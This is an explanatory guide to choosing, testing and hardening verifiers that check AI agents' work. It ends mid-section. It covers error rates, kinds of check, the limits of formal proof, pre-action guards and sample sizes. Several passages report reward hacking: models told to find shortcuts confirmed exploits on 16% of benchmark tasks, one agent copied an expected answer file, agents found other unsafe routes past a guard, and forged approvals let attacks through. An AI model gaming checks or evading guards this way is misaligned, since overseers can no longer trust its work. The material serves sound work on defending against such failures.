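# How strong are the checks on AI agents' work? Choosing, testing and hardening verifiers

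## What a verifier does and what makes it strong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a goal, calls tools such as a command line or a database, reads the results, and continues until it judges that it has finished or runs out of budget. A verifier is anything that takes an agent's action or output and returns a verdict or score on whether it is acceptable. It can be a ten-line rule, a test suite, a proof checker, a second language model, or a person who approves or rejects the work. A specification states what counts as acceptable, and most verifiers check only part of it.

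In the most common agent design, the model that does the work also decides whether the work is good enough. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, object that nothing outside the loop can then reject its output, so an agent that makes no progress continues until its budget runs out instead of reporting failure. They want a separate component to judge the work and its verdict to bind the agent. An engineer can arrange both fairly easily, but it is much harder to get verdicts that are right and that stay right when an agent can gain from a wrong one.

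### What there is to check

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, most of them bugs. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the agent gets the code from before the fix and the text of the issue, and writes a patch. Two sets of tests then run on the patched code. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and should now pass. The pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and should still pass. A patch counts as a solution only if all the tests in both sets pass.

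Suppose an agent is fixing a login form that lets people in with an empty password, an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Midway through, the agent proposes a shell command. A verifier can inspect the command and the current state of the machine, then allow or refuse it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls a refusal a clean failure, because the agent learns of it and can try something else. It calls an action that goes through but does something other than what was intended a silent failure. However, the verifier has to judge one step without knowing the steps that will follow. A system could check the whole plan in advance, but only if the agent has one, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Checking the full record afterwards is too late to prevent harm.

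The transcript records the agent's steps, so it shows whether the agent read the authentication code, edited it and ran the tests. A verifier that required one exact sequence of steps would reject good work that took a different route. The verifier in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in changing environments, therefore allows unlimited reading and checks only the actions that change something. It compares those actions with a reference sequence and accepts any order that respects their dependencies.

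A verifier can also check the final state, here the patched repository. It can run tests against the repository and query the security log to confirm that it now records a blocked attempt. Such a query may run before the update appears in the log. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives its checks a third verdict, "unknown", for systems in which updates take a while to show.

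The agent's own report that the bug is gone and all tests pass comes last. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent writes "Your flight has been booked," and the database shows whether the reservation exists. A report takes almost no effort to read, but it is very weak evidence on its own because the agent wrote it.

### Kinds of verifier, uses of a verdict

Programmatic verifiers are ordinary code, such as a rule, a schema check, a test suite or a proof checker. Most return the same verdict on the same input every time, but Afoud and Wu point out that this repeatability doesn't make the verdict correct, because a check passes any error that its condition does not cover.

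Learned verifiers are trained models. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to give a verdict on an output. A reward model gives a numerical score, and a process reward model scores each step. To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick the threshold above which a run passes, and *E-valuator* (2025) points out that the scores carry no guarantee about how often the resulting decision will be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that whether a verifier tends to accept bad work or reject good work depends on what it checks and who built it, not only on the kind of verifier.

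A system can use the verdict on the login patch in three ways. It can block a command or keep the patch out of the product. It can choose a patch that passes from ten the agent has written. It can also reward the agent. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verdict is the training signal, and training makes the agent more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepted.

### Two errors and one index

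A false acceptance is a wrong output that the verifier passes. A false rejection is a correct output that it fails. Papers usually call these false positives and false negatives, respectively, but the two terms swap meanings when a verifier looks for danger. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks risky commands from a coding agent. Its "false positives" are harmless actions that the classifier blocked, which makes them false rejections.

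Completeness and soundness are older terms from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a sceptical verifier. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability, and soundness means that it rarely accepts a false one. In that theory, both error probabilities shrink exponentially with the number of rounds of questioning. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) adapts the format to language models but states explicitly that the guarantees do not carry over. On questions beyond the verifier's knowledge, the accuracy of its verdicts fell to near chance.

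The false-acceptance rate is a share of the wrong outputs, and the false-rejection rate is a share of the correct ones. Measuring either takes an oracle, a trusted source of the correct verdict. The Youden index combines the two:

J = 1 − (false-acceptance rate) − (false-rejection rate)

J runs from −1 to 1, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains for noisy rewards. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier with J = 0 passes wrong outputs just as often as correct ones, and one with J below 0 passes wrong outputs more often.

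Now take 1,000 runs of an agent, of which 300 are correct and 700 wrong, and two verifiers to sort them.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| False-acceptance rate | 10% | 1% |
| False-rejection rate | 5% | 25% |
| Correct runs passed | 285 | 225 |
| Wrong runs passed | 70 | 7 |
| Share of passes that are correct | 80% | 97% |
| J | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Verifier A has the better J and rejects fewer good runs, but Verifier B accepts a tenth as many bad ones. Which one is stronger depends on what it is used for.

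When the verifier is used to block patches, the choice between A and B depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from A to B removes 63 false acceptances and adds 60 false rejections, so B is better if accepting a bad patch does at least about as much harm as rejecting a good one. For a login form, it probably does far more. The choice also depends on how often the agent is correct. If 900 of the 1,000 runs were correct, moving from A to B would remove only 9 false acceptances and add 180 false rejections, so B would be better only if accepting a bad patch did more than twenty times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

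When a verifier is used to choose among attempts, whether A or B is better depends on the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 30% chance of being right, and the system submits any one attempt that passed. With four attempts, A leads to a correct submission 66% of the time and B 63%, because B often passes nothing. With ten attempts, A reaches 79% and B 90%. These figures treat attempts and verifier errors as independent. Real attempts at one task tend to share their mistakes, so extra attempts usually help less than this. For training, J is a sensible first guide, since Gupta and Joshi report that the learning signal scales with it when errors are random. By that measure, A is better.

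The trade-off can occur within a single product. The fast first filter of Anthropic's command classifier wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of the actions it flagged cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions let through to 17%. J barely changed, from about 0.85 to 0.83, even though the classifier would behave very differently for users. The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions.

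### Wrong verdict or wrong specification

All of this assumes that "correct" has a settled meaning. A verifier makes an error when its verdict doesn't match the specification. But if the specification doesn't match what people want, even a verifier that makes no errors will approve bad work.

Both problems appear in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions. That noise was considerable. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had merged, which is a reason not to treat any reviewer as infallible. Some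 of the rejected AI patches did not solve the issue or broke other code; these are false acceptances, which better tests would catch. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. If the specification is "resolve the issue and break nothing", passing these was correct, and the specification leaves out something the maintainers care about.

Good work can fail for the same reason. Anthropic mentions tasks that asked for a script without naming a file path, even though the tests assumed a particular one. It also describes a model that "failed" an evaluation by finding a loophole in an airline's policy, though this served the customer better than the expected solution would have. Faults like these are common enough to make a benchmark unreliable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor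 to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes these tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. A builder can loosen a test that is too strict, but a vague task has to be rewritten because even a perfect verifier would have nothing definite to check. Gupta and Joshi conclude that when a judge scores against a rubric, improving the judge fixes only the verifier's errors.

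### Four parts of strength

People usually measure a verifier by its error rates on a set of labelled runs, but its strength also depends on what evidence it bases its verdict on, how much of the specification it covers, and how well it resists an agent that is trying to get its work accepted.

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, isolated the effect of evidence on a verifier's verdicts. They gave the same verifier two views of each finished run from four benchmarks. One view was complete, and the other had some steps folded into a single summary action, hidden behind a hand-off to another agent, or cut from the history. Of the verdicts that were correct on the full view, about 31% became wrong or unusable under folding or hand-off, and 20% when earlier history was missing. Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. On the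 reduced view, verifiers that judged directly tended to give wrong verdicts, while those that first had to cite their evidence tended to abstain, which is safer if someone can review the case.

But more evidence can also make a verifier worse, because the agent wrote some of it. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool outputs from the command classifier's input so that the agent cannot influence its decision with arguments. Leaving that text in made the classifier worse on a test set of overreaching actions. Without it, however, the classifier cannot determine whether a job number in a command came from a real query or the agent made it up.

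Coverage is the range of failures a verifier would detect. Tests for the login bug might try an empty password and a null one but no other malformed input. This gap may not show in the error rate if the agents under test rarely produce a patch that fails only on those other inputs. Checks on final state can have gaps too. According to *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, an incomplete check can pass partial success as complete success.

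Errors on ordinary outputs are the easiest to measure. The *Gaia2* verifier agreed with human-style labels on 98% of 450 runs. But a single average can hide errors that are concentrated on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that accept too many outputs but still separate right from wrong on average. It found that close to half of the wrongly given reward went to outputs with real bugs, and that this reward was concentrated on tasks an audit could have identified in advance.

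### How hard the agent pushes

The remaining part, resistance, depends on what the agent is trying to do. Under ordinary pressure, the agent is trying to do the task and doesn't choose its mistakes to get past the verifier. The pressure changes when the agent looks for an exploit, which is a way to get the verifier's acceptance without doing the task. Reward hacking is using exploits to get reward, in training or in evaluation. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which an attacker succeeds.

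A blind attacker knows the task and the working environment but cannot read the verifier. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to find shortcuts as blind attackers on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, and confirmed exploits on 323 tasks (16%). A verifier-aware attacker can read the verifier's source or internals, but not change them, and so can target a particular check. On one task in the same work, none of 49 blind attempts found an exploit that attackers with the source found twice. A verifier that withstands blind attacks may therefore still have exploits that those attacks missed.

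Results at one level of pressure do not convert into results at another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the command classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after hardening. Hardening means changing a verifier so that known and similar exploits fail while correct outputs still pass. The company warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Its earlier figure for real overreaching actions was higher, at 17%, though it came from different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

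Training puts a different kind of pressure on a verifier. An agent in training is often blind, and nobody needs to tell it to cheat. But it makes many attempts, and each acceptance reinforces the behavior that produced it, honest or not. The risk therefore depends on whether the verifier's errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which an agent cannot learn to cause, from systematic ones, which are tied to some feature of the output, such as its format or a keyword. If the 7 wrong runs that verifier B passed share a feature that the agent can reproduce at will, training can push B's false-acceptance rate far above 1%, even if nobody changes B's code.

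## Choosing the kind of check

When an agent reports that it has fixed a login bug, a builder can check the report in many ways, from asking a second model to proving a theorem about the code. The kind of check limits what a pass can establish. Better engineering can make a syntax check more accurate, but even a perfect one can't show that a login form is secure.

### From self-report to proof

An agent's own report doesn't show that its work is correct. Some systems ask the agent to review its work before it stops, and others use a separate critic. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared 17 such designs on coding tasks. The results support using extra computation on a separate critic to improve the work. Critics did better when they reviewed the agent's changes than when they reviewed the record of its steps.

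A pass from an LLM judge shows that a model found the output acceptable, given the evidence and instructions it received. Judges can assess qualities that are hard to code, such as whether a slide is readable, but their verdicts can vary from run to run. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied verifiers that Scale AI uses for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary office software. Scale AI's production judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. A judge also gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 out of 1, because the software that prepared its input had left out the charts. It still marked the items about those charts as correct, without having seen them. With the charts included, the memo scored 0.98.

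Rules and schemas test properties that code can read directly from the output. A rule might require that the login patch is valid Python and changes only the authentication folder. A pass shows only that the patch meets those two conditions, so a patch that deleted the password check could also pass.

Tests run the code, so a pass shows that it behaved as expected on the tested inputs, but weak tests show very little. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating verifiers, describes a task about locating damage on a plate, for which a coding agent wrote a verifier that checked only the program's interface. This verifier accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. A better verifier placed damage at known points and rejected the placeholder. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends checking the tests themselves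 for correctness and quality.

A verifier can also compare the output with a reference, such as a recorded answer or the result from a trusted program. A pass shows that the output matches the reference, but not that the agent did the work. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that opened the expected answer file and copied it word for word. A strict comparison can also reject good work. One task in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for computer-use agents, has dozens of steps but only one comparison with a reference file, at the end. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scored 0 on this task and two weaker models scored 1.

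A formal proof can cover every possible input. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so a pass shows that the theorem holds, but not that it states what its author meant.

### Two published rankings

Which check on this list is strongest depends on the question. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a book on building agents, orders checks by reliability and puts human review at the top as the "gold standard", then gives deterministic verifiers the same title in the next subsection. Both can deserve it, because a person can decide whether a patch does what the customer wanted, while code is far better at comparing 10,000 rows without a mistake. People also get tired, and *AgentLens* (2026) calls human annotation of long coding runs exhausting and error-prone. In informal trials, its human annotators agreed with an LLM judge at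 least as often as with each other.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) orders checks on a scale called Verification Autonomy Levels, based on where the condition being checked comes from and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Source of the condition | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own declaration | Nothing | "I checked it" |
| L1 | A fixed rule derived from the task's text or code | The output matches the rule | A schema check |
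| L2 | An objective reference, independent of the generator | Each proposed answer is correct | Substituting a root into an equation |
| L3 | A property that an algorithm can always decide | No answer is missing, for that property | Comparing complete sets of solutions |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | No case is missing, across the domain | The memory-safety checker in the Rust language |
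| L5 | Any property whatever | Everything | None, because it is impossible |

L5 fails for several reasons. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide every question about what programs do. No procedure can settle every claim about the world, such as a medical diagnosis, and matters of taste have no fixed truth to check against. Yin therefore caps checks on open-ended factual claims at L2. L3 and L4 guarantees hold only within a domain that the builder has declared in advance, such as polynomial equations up to degree four. The builder can't define the domain as whatever the solver happens to solve.

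A reference qualifies for L2 only if the causes of its errors are uncorrelated with the causes of the agent's errors. An answer from a second language model comes from outside the agent, but Yin classes it as L0 because the two models can go wrong in the same way. *FormalJudge* (2026), for example, tests a verifier on runs by eight LLM agents and takes the "ground truth" from another language model, Claude 4.5 Opus (the "God Judge"). By Yin's test, the resulting accuracy figures measure only the verifier's agreement with Claude.

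Some second models are probably useful as references even if they share some of the agent's errors, and a builder can measure how much the errors overlap. Suppose the agent and the reference are each wrong on 10% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of items. If both are wrong on 6%, the reference is wrong on 60% of the items where the agent needs correcting.

Recomputing the agent's answer with ordinary code avoids asking another model, but it can repeat the agent's error. If the agent set up the wrong equation, solving it again confirms only the arithmetic, and the answer is still wrong. Yin calls this kind of check a silver reference and places it at L1.

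An L2 check establishes that every answer the agent proposed is correct, while an L3 check establishes that the agentProposed every correct answer. In one of Yin's experiments, the correct values of a were 0 and 2, but the system proposed only a = 2. Substituting 2 into the problem gave a pass, since substitution tests only the proposed values. Comparing the proposed set with the full set of solutions gave a fail because 0 was missing.

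The same distinction matters in many agent tasks. If an agent has to refund every customer who was charged twice, checking the refunds can find a wrong one but can't find a customer the agent overlooked, even if every refund is checked.

Yin's paper is a single-author conceptual preprint, and its own case studies include negative results. On 20 mathematics problems, a system that split each problem into parts and verified them solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs. The same model without these steps solved all 20 every time. Verification therefore couldn't have improved the score, so the result doesn't show that verification is useless, but the added steps clearly made the results worse. The levels also need more testing. Language models that applied the scheme independently agreed well with each other (a kappa of about 0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less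 with Yin (0.43 to 0.55). No independent human raters have tried it.

Yin also states that a check's level does not measure its reliability. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails uses language models to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, so both checks are L0. In Yin's trials, the input check blocked every attack and the output check blocked none. A check's level indicates the most a pass could mean, but only measured error rates can show how often its verdicts are right.

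### Where the usual order fails

Code that inspects the result is sometimes a much more accurate check than a model that looks at it. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both with human verdicts on 120 completed computer tasks. The final programmatic verifier matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and an LLM judge on 95, although both used the same checklist. The programmatic verifier had better evidence because it could read the application's state directly, while the judge worked from screenshots.

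Such code can miss serious errors when nobody tests it properly, as Scale's study shows. Shi and colleagues used coding models to generate 603 programmatic verifiers for office tasks. All of them passed the usual sanity check of giving the reference answers a perfect score. The team then corrupted the most important number in the deliverable for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 corrupted documents failed. The score stayed at 1.0 on 25 tasks and fell by between 0.4% and 10.7% on the other 13.

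The small drops came from averaging. If a verifier gives equal weight to twenty items, a financial memo with the wrong headline figure can still score 95%. Shi and colleagues recommend a hard gate for such facts, so that one wrong figure fails the whole document. They also recommend testing any verifier on a deliberately corrupted good answer before trusting it. They report that their programmatic verifiers agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items that the judge passed. That figure leaves out the items that the judge failed, so it doesn't measure how often the code accepted something the judge rejected. The study is a company's account of its own verifiers and gives few details of the method, but any builder can easily repeat the corruption test.

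LLM judges can also do as well as tests. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) compared the two as filters for training data. A model wrote several solutions to each programming problem, and either a set of tests or an LLM judge decided which to keep. The team then trained the same small model on each filtered set. Models trained on the judges' selections were about as good as those trained on selections from "structured" tests, which target edge cases, and better than those trained on selections from simple tests. Yet the judges and the structured tests shared only about a third of their selections.

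The comparison measured how well the trained models wrote code, so it doesn't show that the judges' verdicts were as accurate as the tests'. A language model had also written the tests. When human experts reviewed the simple tests for 300 problems, they rated only 21% as correct and complete, and another 54% as correct but incomplete. About half of the solutions that failed these tests passed tests written by junior experts. The result is evidence against the assumption that running code always beats asking a model. It fits Yin's view fairly well, since in both cases a model decided what to check.

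### What a proof leaves open

Most people rank formal proof as the strongest kind of check, and it deserves that rank for the narrow claim it certifies. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a component called the kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. But someone first has to translate the problem from ordinary language into that statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five benchmarks used to measure AI provers and found that most of the defects arise in this translation.

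Some translation errors come from Lean's conventions. Division by zero returns zero, and subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A translation can therefore look right but mean something else. Other translations drop a condition from the original problem or include contradictory conditions, from which any conclusion follows.

Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings across 13 released versions of the five benchmarks. The versions overlap and many findings are only warnings, so this total is not a count of broken problems. Machine-checkable certificates confirm the defect in 398 of the findings, half of which concern the use of axioms in a single benchmark. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) gives a better idea of the error rate, with a hand-checked count of translation mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (32%) in published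 Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, one of the five.

These defects can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 flawed statements that no prover could have proved. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. A statement that is too weak can instead raise the score. The AI system Aristotle solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof. The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean, now fixed, let some proofs appear to succeed without a proper kernel check, and it affected at least three proofs claimed for one AI prover.

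Human review is a good way to check whether a translation is faithful, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it the gold standard, but reviewers still miss errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated 50 recent theorems into Lean by hand over ten months, and mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed each translation in depth. Two AI models then found real mistakes in 11 of the 50. People still had to confirm these findings, because language models can raise many false alarms. In the earlier Lean audit, one detected 91% of the errors in a set of known cases, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

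The same problem arises in proving that an agent's plan is safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the intended meaning. If a model writes the specification and nobody reviews it, the proof will often be about the wrong task.

### Checks before an action runs

Tests usually examine finished work, which is too late for an action that nobody can undo. *Look Before You Leap* studies lightweight checks on shell commands and file edits before they take effect. It aims to turn silent failures into refusals that the agent can respond to.

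For shell commands, the verifier checks that the syntax is valid, that the program exists and that the program's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, it accepted 4.2% of the invalid ones and rejected 10% of the valid ones. All of these false rejections happened because the verifier had failed to extract real options from the help text. The syntax and program checks alone rejected no valid commands and caught half of the invalid ones. They caught half because the test set contained four kinds of error in equal numbers, and these checks look for two of them.

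A gate can therefore block a command that fails the first two checks but only warn about a suspicious option. The verifier can also abstain on an ambiguous type of option, which cut false rejections to 7% without missing any more errors. But the invalid commands in the test set contained no options of that type, so the test could not have detected errors missed by abstaining.

For edits, safety depends heavily on how the agent specifies the location. Suppose an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file just after someone has added a line at the top. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In the experiment, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files edited this way. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced and required an exact match either changed the right place or failed with an error. Looser matching succeeded more often but changed the wrong place in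 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts.

The proposed guard refuses an edit if the quoted text is too short, matches more than one place, or resembles its best match only slightly more than the next best. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it refused too many edits, applying only 51% of those to files that had changed in the meantime, compared with 98% for loose matching.

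That trade makes sense if a refusal only means that the agent has to try once more, but the consequences may be worse. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study, and the survey rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain, but the result is a reason to measure completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

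*Look Before You Leap* also assumes that the agent is making honest mistakes. The guard checks whether an action is valid and unambiguous, so it will allow a well-formed command that deletes the wrong customer's data. An agent that tries to get around the guard requires other defences, such as a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach. It is also unclear how much the guard would help in ordinary use, because the errors in the experiments were artificial. The only real model output in the study was 42 commands and 9 edits, all valid.

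### An agent that edits files and sends email

Suppose a sports club gives an agent a new table of fees. The agent has to update each member's fee in the membership file and email everyone whose fee has changed.

The builder first has to break "did it correctly" into conditions and decide which of them code can check. A model can draft the list, but it should not make that decision. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models to make it for 73 rules from a credit agent and found that the models agreed on the obvious cases and made the same mistakes on the difficult ones. The sample is small, with only 24 rules that needed judgement. It is safer to write each check and run it on cases with known verdicts.

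| When | Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an edit | The edit quotes the text it replaces, and the quote matches exactly one place | The edit will go where the agent specified | Whether the new fee is right |
| After all edits | Separate code works out every fee and compares the whole file | Every member has the right fee | Whether the fee table is right |
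| Before sending | The recipients are exactly the members whose fee changed, and each email states the fee in the file | Nobody is missing or included by mistake | Whether the wording is clear |
| Before sending | An LLM judge reads each email as the member will see it | A model found the wording acceptable | Mistakes that the judge shares with the agent |
| Before sending | The treasurer approves the text and the list | The club authorised these emails | Whether the treasurer read them carefully |
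| After sending | Code queries the mail server | The server accepted each email | Whether it reached the member |

The strictest checks come before sending because the club can restore a file from a backup but cannot recall an email. The edit check is the least important of the six, since the full comparison would find a misplaced fee anyway. It is still worth having because the agent learns of the mistake at once.

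The comparison after the edits is the main check, and it depends on an independent reference. The separate code should read the original fee table, which the agent must not be able to change, and it should not reuse the agent's calculations. If a language model writes this code, someone should review it and then change one fee in a correct file to confirm that the check fails. A single wrong fee should fail the whole run. Because the code goes through every member, it also shows whether the agent missed anyone. A formal proof would add little, because the list is finite and the code can check all of it.

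The builder can remove the need for a judge by giving the agent a fixed template in which only the name and the fee vary. The treasurer then approves the wording once, and code can check the rest. If members need individual explanations, the judge is still needed, and a person should read at least some of the emails.

The treasurer's approval shows only that the action was permitted. Yin separates evidence that someone authorised an action from evidence that a fact is true or that an action took place. A system that confuses them could treat an approved email as an accurate one. Approval records also need protection. Yin cites a gate that blocked every unauthorised action in tests as long as its records were intact, but when 10% of the confirmation records were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The club's system should therefore store approvals where the agent cannot write, and tie each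 one to the exact text and list of recipients. The gate, rather than the agent, should hold the mail account's password, because an agent that can send email directly can skip every check in the table.

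## Measuring a verifier's errors on ordinary outputs

The sports club's builder has chosen six checks without knowing how often any of them is wrong. To find out, the builder collects outputs from the agent, labels each one correct or wrong using a more reliable source than the verifier, audits a sample of the labels, and counts the verifier's two kinds of error. The labelling and the counting are easy to get wrong. The error rates apply only under ordinary pressure, not under deliberate attack.

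### Sampling and labelling

A verifier's errors depend on the agent and the tasks, so the outputs used to measure them should come from the agent the verifier will check, working on the tasks that agent will do. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested rule checkers, which decide whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem matches a reference answer. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected 8,000 answers from several models. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference. Two people then labelled 200 of the answers and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.933).

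GPT-4o was a better source than the rules because it could recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar format. Under Yin's scheme, GPT-4o's labels guarantee nothing on their own, so the human audit matters a great deal. A source can also be better because it has more evidence or time. For the club, that could be a person who opens the membership file and reads every email.

A small audit gives only a rough estimate of how often a verifier is wrong. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics problems, reports a manual check of 50 verdicts from its automatic proof judge, in which reviewers accepted 45. With so few verdicts checked, the share they would accept overall could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The figure also doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. The reviewers assessed the judge's reasoning along with its score, which may have made them more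 likely to agree. Labeling an output before looking at the verifier's verdict is safer.

Label errors distort a verifier's measured false-acceptance rate most when the agent is usually right. Verifier B from the earlier example passes 1% of wrong outputs and rejects 25% of correct ones. If 900 of the agent's outputs are correct and 100 are wrong, a labeller who marks 2% of the correct outputs as wrong adds 18 correct outputs to the 100 wrong ones. B passes 13 or 14 of those 18, plus one output that really is wrong, so its false-acceptance rate appears to be about 12% instead of 1%.

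The builder should therefore read every output on which the verifier and the label disagree, and also a random sample of those on which they agree, because the verifier and the labeller may have made the same mistake. The builder should check published reference labels in the same way. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, are wrong, and that 62% of a sample of database-query tasks contain annotation errors.

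### How many outputs to label

Suppose a verifier rejects all 300 wrong outputs in a sample. If its false-acceptance rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So the result rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but rates up to that level are still possible. If a verifier rejects all n wrong outputs in a sample, the 95% upper limit on its false-acceptance rate is roughly 3/n.

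| Wrong outputs, all rejected | Upper limit on the false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only wrong outputs count towards n, so if the agent is right 95% of the time, the builder needs about 6,000 outputs to find 300 wrong ones. One false acceptance among those 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

When the verifier does make errors, the builder can report a Wilson interval, which works better than the usual textbook interval for small samples and rare errors. For an observed rate p among n outputs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

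(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Anthropic's command classifier let through nine of 52 dangerous actions (17%). The formula gives a range of 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the published one.

These calculations assume that each output is independent evidence, which is false if the sample contains several attempts at the same task. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) uses a standard correction for this. With k outputs per task and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective sample size is

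n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 among eight answers to the same problem. At that level, 300 outputs grouped this way carry about as much information as 64 independent ones, so even if none were falsely accepted, the true false-acceptance rate could still be nearly 5%. The survey notes that the shared difficulty of a problem may explain some of the correlation, but the effective sample size shrinks whatever the cause. One output from each of 300 tasks is therefore much better evidence than eight outputs from each of 38.

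The builder can label fewer outputs by sampling some groups more heavily than others. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) send a random 10% of a rule checker's rejections to a small language model and multiply the number of mistakes it finds by ten to estimate the total. The same method works for accepted outputs. The estimate is less precise than one from checking every output, since each mistake in the sample stands for ten, and it includes any errors the language model makes.

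### Shares that look like error rates

Many papers report precision and recall instead of the two error rates. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, so it equals one minus the false-rejection rate. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and it depends on how often the agent is right.

A checker with 99% precision doesn't necessarily have a low false-acceptance rate. Suppose its recall is 86%. If 800 of 1,000 outputs are correct, it accepts 688 of them and about 7 of the 200 wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of 3.5%. If 950 are correct, it accepts 817 of them and about 8 of the 50 wrong ones, a rate of about 17%.

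The share of rejections that are mistaken is similarly confused with the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Cai and colleagues describe this result accurately in their text, but a caption in the same paper presents 38% as a false-rejection rate. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, then cites it as one. If the checker accepted no wrong answers, the same 38.5% would mean a false-rejection rate of 16% for a model that is right 80% of the time and 63% for one that is right half the time.

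### Rules that compare answers

Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that three widely used checkers had precision above 99%, but their recall averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on one of the harder datasets. A rule may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90°. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives the study's average recall as 86% to 93% in mathematics and only 35% to 58% in general science. The mathematics datasets were an easy test because most of their creators had selected short answers that rules could check.

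Xin measured the same weakness without labels. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a space or writing a fraction differently, so a checker that rejects a rewrite has made a false rejection. Xin tested four configurations of common checkers, scoring each only on the forms of answer it is meant to handle.

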